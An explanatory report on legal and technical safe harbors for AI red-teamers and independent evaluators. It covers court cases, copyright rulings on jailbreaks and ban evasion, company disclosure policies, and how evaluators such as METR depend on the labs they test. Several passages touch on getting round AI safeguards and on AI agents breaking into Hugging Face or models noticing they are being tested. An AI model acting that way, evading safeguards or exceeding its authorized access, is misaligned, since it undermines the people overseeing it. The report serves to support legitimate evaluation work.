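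These figures assume that one suit does not make another more likely. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in connection with one lawsuit within about two months, so that assumption may be wrong. Responding to a subpoena normally costs much less than defending a suit, but a fund that can help only one or two groups at a time would still struggle. It could prepare by keeping a reserve and recruiting several law firms in advance. If the demands are similar, the lawyers can also share research and write one set of objections for all the recipients to adapt.

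Legal funding also rarely pays for the staff time a dispute takes up. Staff have to search the files, explain the work to the lawyers and decide which sources need a warning. At The Midas Project, Johnston was the only person who could do this, and it left him less time to investigate AI companies. A funder could help by paying for a temporary researcher as well as a lawyer.

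## Safe harbors, from software security to AI

A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue researchers who test its products within stated rules, which makes them less likely to need a legal defence fund. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or limit their accounts. Legal safe harbors first became common in software security, where people who look for flaws have spent more than two decades persuading companies, prosecutors and copyright officials to protect them. These protections only partly cover AI evaluators, because most of the rules protect security research and many AI tests are about something else.

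### From legal threats to disclosure policies

In 2001 a recording industry group threatened a team led by Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, over a paper on defeating digital watermarks meant to protect music from copying. The industry had invited people to try to break the watermarks. The threat cited Section 1201, the copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls, and the researchers withdrew their paper from a conference that had accepted it. They presented it at another conference four months later, after asking a court to declare that they could legally do so.

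Many software companies have since decided they want outsiders' help. They publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell researchers what they may test, how to report a flaw and how long to wait before publishing it, usually about 90 days. Some also offer a bug bounty, a payment for each flaw. A disclosure policy becomes a legal safe harbor if the company promises not to sue people who follow it.

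*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) examined how readily companies would give such a promise when asked. Two professors and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, emailed 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test one product each. Three of the four also sent letters to the legal departments of companies that did not reply. The study left out 16 companies that may never have received the request and six others, most of which wanted a phone call that the study's rules did not allow. Of the remaining 53, 15 gave permission, five refused, ten replied without deciding and 23 never answered.

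The professors got permission from 13 of the 33 companies they asked, and the independent researchers from only 2 of 20. The professors' university affiliation probably helped, but it may not explain the whole gap. Companies with a public disclosure policy seemed somewhat more willing to agree, and 15 of the companies the professors asked already had one, compared with 3 of those the independent researchers asked.

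Permission often came with conditions. Four of the 15 companies wanted editorial control over the published report, and two wanted the researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who asks for permission can therefore end up with a gag clause she would have avoided by not asking. The study doesn't show how many companies would have sued, because a company can ignore a request without planning to sue. But two researchers the team had tried to recruit dropped out because they feared companies would retaliate against them just for asking.

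Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed 110 people who look for security flaws. Nearly half had feared legal action over their work, and just over half of those said the fear had stopped or changed a project. One wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade." About 22% had received a legal threat, but only two had been defendants in court. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, and people with a bad experience had more reason to do so. The survey also predates most of the legal changes that now protect security researchers from prosecution.

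### What courts and prosecutors changed

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake job seeker and employer profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited fake profiles, and the academics feared prosecution under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under that law. He then dismissed the case because the academics no longer had reason to fear prosecution under it.

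One trial judge's reading does not bind other judges. The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* a year later gave that reading some support but did not settle the question.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to justify a charge. But companies can still sue under the CFAA, and a later administration can withdraw the policy.

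In 2015 the Librarian of Congress exempted some good-faith security research from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and later rulemakings widened the exemption. It covers research on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has authorized the work. This suits someone who buys a thermostat and takes it apart at home. But a chatbot runs on the company's computers, so a researcher would need the company's authorization to use the exemption.

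### Why many AI tests do not count as security research

A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's messages has found a security flaw. If she finds that it gives worse career advice to women, tells a teenager how to hide an eating disorder or reproduces scenes from a film, she has found a defect that may hurt more people but involves no break-in. The Justice Department's definition does not clearly cover research into such defects, and companies have copied that definition into their own promises. IBM (2025), for example, uses nearly the same wording and protects only research on a "security flaw or vulnerability".

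HackerOne (2025), which runs bug bounties for others, told the White House science office that people who test AI for harms unrelated to security "remain exposed to legal risk". It had asked the Justice Department to extend its charging policy to them. The department seemed sympathetic. It had supported a copyright exemption for people who test AI models for bias, and in 2024 it said it was revising its guidance on disclosure policies to encourage AI red-teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. But in January 2026 HackerOne's chief legal officer still said the charging policy did not necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

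The risk of prosecution is probably smaller than this gap suggests. A person who sends odd prompts through her own paid account has at most broken the company's terms, and prosecutors have instructions not to charge people for that alone. The researchers in *Sandvig* were looking for discrimination, not security flaws, so that ruling fits many AI tests better than the 2022 policy does. The gap matters more in dealings with companies, because a safe harbor that covers only security research gives AI evaluators very little protection.

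### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

The AI researchers' failed bid for a Section 1201 exemption began with a petition from Jonathan Weiss about bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register of Copyrights opposed the exemption mainly because she thought the researchers did not need it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) discusses the techniques the researchers had described.

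| Technique | Does it violate Section 1201? | The Register's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | No | The researcher logs in with valid credentials and does not bypass the login system |
| Spacing out requests, or changing internet addresses, to avoid usage limits | Probably not | The limits do not effectively control access to a copyrighted work |
| Jailbreak prompts | Probably not | The system handles them like any other prompt |
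| Training a model further in a way that weakens its safeguards | Probably not | Even harmless further training can weaken them |
| Hacking the login system | Possibly | A password check is a classic access control |

The researchers also had trouble proving that Section 1201 had stopped any work. They cited a jailbreak study that excluded Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, from its main experiment because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. They also cited the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney had banned after he showed that its image generator could reproduce film frames. Southen opened two more accounts and finished his project. An exemption would not have stopped either company from closing accounts. The Register added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that ordinary testing was otherwise illegal.

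Her reasoning is persuasive on the evidence she had, but it doesn't bind a judge. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with her about accounts and usage limits but not about all jailbreaks. It thought a prompt that extracts the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot, could violate Section 1201. An evaluator who wants to publish those instructions still has some reason to consult a lawyer.

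The Register also noted that, in saying Section 1201 does not cover the creation of new accounts after a ban, she was not approving of the practice. The CFAA might cover it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorization by continuing to use them after Facebook told it to stop. Because of that precedent, a researcher who returns under another name after a ban faces more legal risk under the CFAA than under copyright law.

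In its new rulemaking, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on October 28, 2026, that the Register intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will need a fuller review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Security researchers can therefore expect to keep theirs until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7 to submit evidence. To do better than in 2024, AI researchers would need to document a specific study that someone dropped because of Section 1201, or a company's threat based on it.

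### The proposal for two safe harbors

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies voluntarily offer a legal and a technical safe harbor. Both would cover any behavior that a company's usage policy prohibits, including hateful or dangerous output, as well as security flaws.

The paper's main evidence was that companies had suspended researchers' accounts. Its authors knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, most of them by Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check the number of suspensions or what the researchers had done. Southen, one of the co-authors, was the public example. They also described colleagues who had chosen milder tests, or shared their results only with friends, because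 they did not know what a company would tolerate. They acknowledged that this sample was skewed because it left out people who had been too worried to start.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any terms of service that prohibited the tests. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

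Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for such research. It would not restrict a project on the grounds that the results might hurt the company's interests, and it would reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. Even with reasonable efforts, an automated system could close an account by accident, so the right to appeal is at least as important as the promise not to penalize accounts.

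Researchers, for their part, would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's private data would have to stop testing, report it and delete her copies.

Longpre and colleagues considered who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith to be the most important condition of the legal safe harbor. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" to make that decision. A company with that power can withdraw its promise from a researcher whose report embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court if the company sued. That is a fairer test, but the researcher would have to pay for a legal defence.

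For accounts, they suggested two ways to limit the company's power over researchers' access. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers, give them access through its own API keys (the codes that identify who is sending requests), and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but let suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

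The paper recommended that the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data, help choose the institutions and perhaps review appeals. The National Science Foundation launched the program as a pilot in 2024. The next year, the foundation cancelled hundreds of grants for research that the new administration opposed, so a reviewer that depends on the foundation might not be independent enough for a politically sensitive study.

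### What companies promise now

When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in early 2024, they found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors that mainly covered security. OpenAI had just extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues still found the wording ambiguous. Cohere allowed people to attack its models if they reported any violations immediately. These findings are dated, but OpenAI's change shows that a company will sometimes broaden its protections when researchers ask.

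The companies' more recent policies still separate security from other safety research. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws and pays for some of the reports. According to CyberScoop, it also selects a network of outside red-teamers and gives them work at its discretion, in some cases as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers who study safety and misuse can apply to a separate program, and OpenAI decides whom to admit.

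CyberScoop found that Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what they need to prove that the vulnerability exists, and they are expected not to tell anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These rules are reasonable for a flaw that thieves could exploit, but the limit on testing is a poor fit for a study of political bias, because one biased answer proves little and the researcher may need thousands of answers.

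Google, Meta and xAI have also restricted attempts to get around safeguards. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits them but lets the company make exceptions for scientific work. Meta's 2024 policy for its Llama 3.2 models prohibited users from intentionally circumventing safety measures. In 2025 xAI told users to respect its safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or otherwise had its permission. When a company grants exceptions case by case, researchers have no assurance before they begin that their work will be allowed.

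Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, and a researcher who runs one on her own computer has no account that the company can suspend. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers did much of their red-teaming on Llama for this reason. But they learn less this way about the products most people use, which often have extra filters and hidden instructions.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to take no legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also promises to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorized work. The safe harbor covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as security flaws, so it fills much of the gap that the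 Justice Department left.

HackerOne's guidance also partly addresses the problem of who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. According to HackerOne, a company should not determine on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to accepted standards and best practices. A company also may not retroactively remove protection from work that qualified for it. But the guidance does not specify who settles a dispute. The safe harbor is also legal rather than technical, since the commitments that HackerOne lists do not include keeping the researcher's account open.

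HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers have to opt in to the AI safe harbor separately. HackerOne's older safe harbor, for security research, applies by default to new programs. But pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the developers of an automated testing tool, found that only 171 of 590 programs (29%) had it. Adoption of the AI version is probably lower, since it is newer and companies have to opt in.

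The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The bank's promise not to sue a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot doesn't bind the model's developer. The developer could object to the researcher's prompts and cut off the bank's access, giving the bank a reason to regret its promise.

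### A researcher banned for testing self-harm advice

In a hypothetical case, a university psychologist wants to know whether a popular chatbot discourages teenagers from hurting themselves. She opens an ordinary account and plans 1,000 conversations in which she poses as a distressed 15-year-old. The chatbot describes self-harm methods in 14 of the first 400 conversations. The company's automated system then flags her prompts and closes the account.

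Under terms like those most companies have used, she has broken a rule against seeking such content. The company's safe harbor does not help her because she has not found a security flaw. She may be able to appeal, but the company's own staff will decide, perhaps without giving a reason. She can still publish her 14 results. If the company sued her for breach of contract, it would have trouble recovering damages for customers it lost after people read them, as X did in its case against CCDH. But she cannot finish the study or check whether a later update fixed the problem, and any other project that used the account has stopped too. Opening a new account would carry legal risk, and the company could close that account as well.

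Under the proposal, she would register the study before starting. The form would give her name, university, API key and timeline, and would say that she expected to break the rules on self-harm. When the system flagged her account, the company would look up the form and check that she belonged to a recognized institution, that her prompts matched the topic and that she had followed the disclosure policy. If she met these conditions, she would normally keep her access. If the company had doubts, it could suspend her, but it would have to give its reasons to her university or supervisor. She could then appeal to an independent reviewer, who would decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

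The difference is large, but the proposal would not solve all her problems. If the company replaced the model within the thirty days, she could not finish the experiment on the version she had been testing. The usual 90-day wait before publishing details is also meant for flaws that become more dangerous once people know about them. Parents would want to hear about this one immediately, as Nancy Olivieri's patients needed to hear about the risks of deferiprone. The proposed rule covers only the details of a flaw, so she could reasonably argue that it lets her warn the public at once while withholding the prompts.

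When an auditor registers, the company also learns who is testing its product and what she is looking for, just as a platform does when a researcher applies for data. The company could then give her account a more cautious version of the chatbot. She could check for this by repeating some conversations through an unregistered account, but the technical safe harbor would not protect that account. Access through a university's API keys would be better, because the company would know only that the requests came from the university.

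An unaffiliated researcher would do worse under the registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues sketched. One criterion is whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, and an independent artist like Southen might not qualify. They wanted to include nonprofits with a record of trusted research, but a newcomer has no such record. In 2017, independent researchers already found it much harder to get permission from software companies, and the same could happen under this scheme.

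### Attackers who pose as researchers

The risk that people who want dangerous information will claim to be doing research is a weak reason for a company to oppose a legal safe harbor. A criminal who wants help with a fraud is not worrying about a lawsuit for breach of contract. If the company did sue, the safe harbor would protect him only if he could show that he had reported what he found and avoided harm.

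The objection is more serious for protections against account closure, because closing an account is often the only way to stop an attack in progress. If a model gives an attacker instructions for a weapon, he keeps them even if a reviewer later decides that he acted in bad faith.

Registration makes impostors easier to detect. Suppose 20,000 accounts a month ask a chatbot about methods of self-harm, and 30 of them belong to researchers. The company cannot investigate 20,000 people to find the 30, so it will probably treat them all alike. If the researchers have registered, it has only 30 forms to check and can go on suspending everyone else. To register, an attacker would need a verifiable position at a university and a plausible project, and would have to leave his name on the form, so most attackers would find it easier to open another ordinary account.

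A malicious user could still get through by stealing a researcher's API key, and a real scientist can have bad intentions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that these trade-offs needed more empirical study. A sensible compromise would be to match the protection to the damage that a single answer could do. A chatbot's racist joke does little harm in a researcher's files, so the company could leave the account open while it investigates. If a researcher tests whether a model can help design a pathogen, the company could stop the test immediately and ask questions afterwards, or it could let only vetted specialists run such tests. Needing the company's permission would make those specialists less independent, but the danger justifies it in this case.

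### What a company's promise cannot bind

A company that gives up its right to sue a researcher cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, particularly sexual images of children, whatever the purpose. A researcher testing whether a model will produce them needs protection from prosecution, which only the government can give. Many US states also have their own versions of the CFAA, according to MIT slides for researchers, and the Justice Department's policy does not bind state prosecutors. A company's safe harbor also would not have helped the researchers whom Congress subpoenaed or the State Department sanctioned.

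Other private parties can also sue the researcher, because the developer's promise not to sue doesn't bind them. If she publishes chatbot output that reproduces a novel or a stranger's medical history, the novelist or the patient could bring a claim. The developer can say that she acted in good faith, which may help persuade a judge, but it cannot waive their claims.

A promise not to sue also does little for a researcher who hopes to work for the company. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said some researchers worry about losing job prospects as well as accounts. No policy can easily fix this, because a company rarely has to explain why it did not hire someone.

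*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. Congress could go further and grant researchers immunity by statute. A company can give up only its own claims, while immunity would also protect researchers from claims by people who had promised them nothing.

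Later managers can also withdraw a voluntary safe harbor. Researchers relied for years on Twitter's free data access, which ended within months of the company's sale. A researcher who relied on a safe harbor while it was in force would have a good argument that the company cannot sue her over those tests, especially if the terms rule out retroactive changes, as HackerOne's do. That argument would not cover tests she runs after the safe harbor is withdrawn. For a three-year study, she should ask for a written commitment that lasts three years and save a dated copy of the policy before each round of testing.

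## Evaluators who depend on the AI companies they test

A company's promise not to sue matters little to an evaluator whose contract already permits her tests. The greater risk to her is that the company can give her less time with its next model, answer fewer of her questions or hire someone else, without having to give a reason. Companies also change evaluators to save money or meet a deadline, so she may never learn whether the company was reacting to her last report.

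The company that sponsored Betty Dong's drug study had a written veto over what she published. An AI company may have some of the same influence without a veto, because nobody else can give evaluators access to its unreleased model. An evaluator who understands this may soften a report without anyone asking her to.

### How evaluators get in, and who pays

METR studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it relies mostly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

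AI companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text they charge for when someone uses a model, and these can be worth a lot. METR (2026) disclosed in an August security update that a thief had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of free credits in three weeks. So even if METR refuses a company's money, it can still need the company's help to run large tests.

Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive the people using them, also tests unreleased models by invitation. Developers often publish its findings in system cards, the reports they issue with new models. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version. Companies do sometimes publish an evaluator's unfavorable findings, but in documents they edit themselves.

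OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to pay its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It also reviews what they publish for confidential information and factual accuracy.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, but the institutes still need companies to give them access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model before release. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Ruberry reports nothing to suggest that Anthropic was punishing the institute for a finding. On December 3 a British minister said in a written answer, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the institute continued to test the most capable models before release.

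METR's agreements have given companies varying degrees of power over its reports.

| METR publication | What METR received | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | Early access to the model and its reasoning, and answers to questions about its training | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Frontier Risk Report, on February and March 2026 | The best internal models of four companies, their raw reasoning and other private information | Each company could redact its own information or withdraw |
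| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

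METR saw data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of internal models, as well as forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

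The main public evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably believe that research had barely accelerated or that it had nearly tripled in speed. METR's conclusion also rested on other evidence, much of which is missing from the report.

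METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. Outsiders who want to predict what happens next therefore have to trust METR on one of the most important points.

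Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would like to know which research methods had worked. But METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and only those who have seen the deleted text, as METR has, can check whether each deletion fits it. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance.

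### How METR could still criticise the August report

METR also judged that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. From one of the private version's indicators, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

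Anthropic's public sentence was literally true of a factor of 1.97, but it suggested a more comfortable margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR could publish this criticism because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information but not METR's opinions. The private estimate was non-public, however, so Anthropic could apparently have removed the numbers, leaving METR with much less support for its accusation. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing METR to publish the figures, but an evaluator should not have to rely on the goodwill of the company it is criticising.

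Anthropic's control of the evidence extends beyond the public report. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked the company for the unredacted version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

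Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He pointed out that a good reason not to publish something may not justify keeping it from Parliament. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but a few committee members reading a document in private are unlikely to help a rival train a better model.

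### The OpenAI investigation

In August 2026 METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Readers could see much more of the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. METR had described its methods in an appendix but had not released its prompts or code.

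The difference does not show that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic. METR was investigating what some agents had done in a single incident and could describe their actions without explaining how OpenAI trains its models. The Anthropic assessment examined the research process that the company wanted to protect.

Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell whether it investigated thoroughly, and a company can more easily hire a lenient evaluator.

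### Time, depth and information

An evaluator who is free to publish can still reach a weak conclusion if she has too little time to test. METR cautioned in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, so the model might be more capable than the results showed. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones.

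When Anthropic offered Apollo early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. The model often remarked that someone seemed to be testing it. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about how the model would otherwise behave, so declining was more honest than presenting a few days' work as reassurance.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators miss problems if they can only send prompts and read the replies. An evaluator who can examine a model's internal calculations can search for dangerous prompts more efficiently. If she can also train the model further, she may uncover abilities that its safeguards hide. Casper and colleagues also wanted evaluators to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results. The paper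 argues mainly from existing technical research and does not measure how many problems each kind of access would reveal.

Evaluators also need information from the developer to interpret test results. Finding no sign of deception in a model's written reasoning is encouraging if the developer never trained the model to make its reasoning look good, but nearly worthless if it did. Only the developer knows whether it did, so METR asked OpenAI such questions directly for its GPT-5 evaluation and had to take some of the answers on trust.

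### What the European code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets rules on evaluators' time and access, and on reprisals. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a systemic risk.

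A company that has signed the code must normally have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test such a model before release. It may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code treats 20 business days as a sign that testers had enough time to assess most risks.

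After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. It must also give them the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can see what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards that were removed. The company must publish its criteria for choosing the evaluators.

The final text does forbid reprisals. A company may not take legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not:

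- intentionally disrupt the service,
- misuse people's private data,
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, or
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

This is a stronger promise than most of the voluntary safe harbors for uninvited researchers, because it covers account closures as well as lawsuits and sets a deadline for publication. But it appears in the rules on monitoring models after release, so it less clearly protects an evaluator who tests an unreleased model under contract. The code also forbids a company from suing her or closing her account, but it doesn't forbid the company from refusing to hire her again, because that is neither a legal nor a technical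 measure.

### Reprisals on record, and self-restraint

There is no public record of an AI company cutting off an invited evaluator because of a critical safety finding. The nearest case is from November 2024, when OpenAI suspended early access to its video generator Sora. Some of the artists testing Sora had complained that OpenAI was using them for unpaid work and publicity, and that they needed its approval before sharing any video. They had also opened the tool to the public without permission, which gave OpenAI an obvious and legitimate reason to suspend access.

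METR's history with Anthropic is evidence against the fear that evaluators who criticize a company will lose access to it. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had also miscounted a missing survey response as a negative one. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. In October, it gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

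METR is unusually secure for an evaluator, though, because it has its own money and is prominent enough that people would notice if a company dropped it. A two-person group might get a different response, and its confidentiality agreement could prevent it from discussing the dispute.

Evaluators' self-restraint is better documented. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the evaluators' need for good relationships with the companies affected their work. They challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to their main assessment.

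An evaluator with no ties to the companies might also leave out a weak and irrelevant claim. Leaving out the comparisons is more worrying, because a government or a customer choosing between companies would want to know which one was more careful. METR stood by its conclusions and was unusually candid about these compromises. Other evaluators may have made similar ones without reporting them, but nobody has measured how common this is.

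### Why companies want limits

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

METR's own security problems support this concern. In May 2026 hackers probed its systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database that outsiders could have reached through a bug. It found no sign that the hackers had taken any of this data. METR already restricted information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who referred to the models by codename (METR, 2026).

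These incidents justify strict rules on where evaluators keep a company's data. Working on company premises and equipment, as METR's six employees now do, reduces the risk of a leak. It also makes the evaluators more dependent on the company, which can see what they open and can end their access immediately. Security does not justify letting the company edit an evaluator's conclusions, because they would rarely help a hacker.

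### What would make evaluators less dependent

Evaluators can negotiate their publication rights before they begin, while they can still turn down the work. The contract should limit redactions to specific grounds, such as security and trade secrets, and set a deadline for the company's review. METR's agreements for the Frontier Risk Report gave the companies no right to approve the final text. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. A contract that covers several models or years would also let the evaluator go longer before needing a new invitation.

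Disclosing redactions warns readers that something is missing. The Frontier Risk Report mentioned only the redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers had to trust METR's judgment about the rest. The table in the November assessment was more useful because it described the missing evidence. Neither approach would reveal that a company had withdrawn. Participants in the Frontier Risk Report could do so without public notice. Evaluators could fix this by announcing at the start which companies are taking part, much as drug researchers register a trial before they know the result.

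Having several evaluators test each model makes it harder for a company to hide a finding. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of leaving out an embarrassing result. If they decide independently, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if all three are worried about losing their next contract with the same company, they may well make the same choice, and the chance could be close to 30%. The 2.7% figure also applies only if all three test for the same thing. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but a biosecurity specialist is unlikely to catch what METR omits about the pace of AI research.

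Pooled funding would help evaluators who now depend on company fees. Companies would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so no single company could threaten an evaluator's income. Pooled funding would help METR less, because it already has independent donors but still needs the companies' models and data. The fund could pay for tokens at the public price, but a developer could still refuse access to an unreleased model.

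A third party could also choose the evaluator. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories there. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

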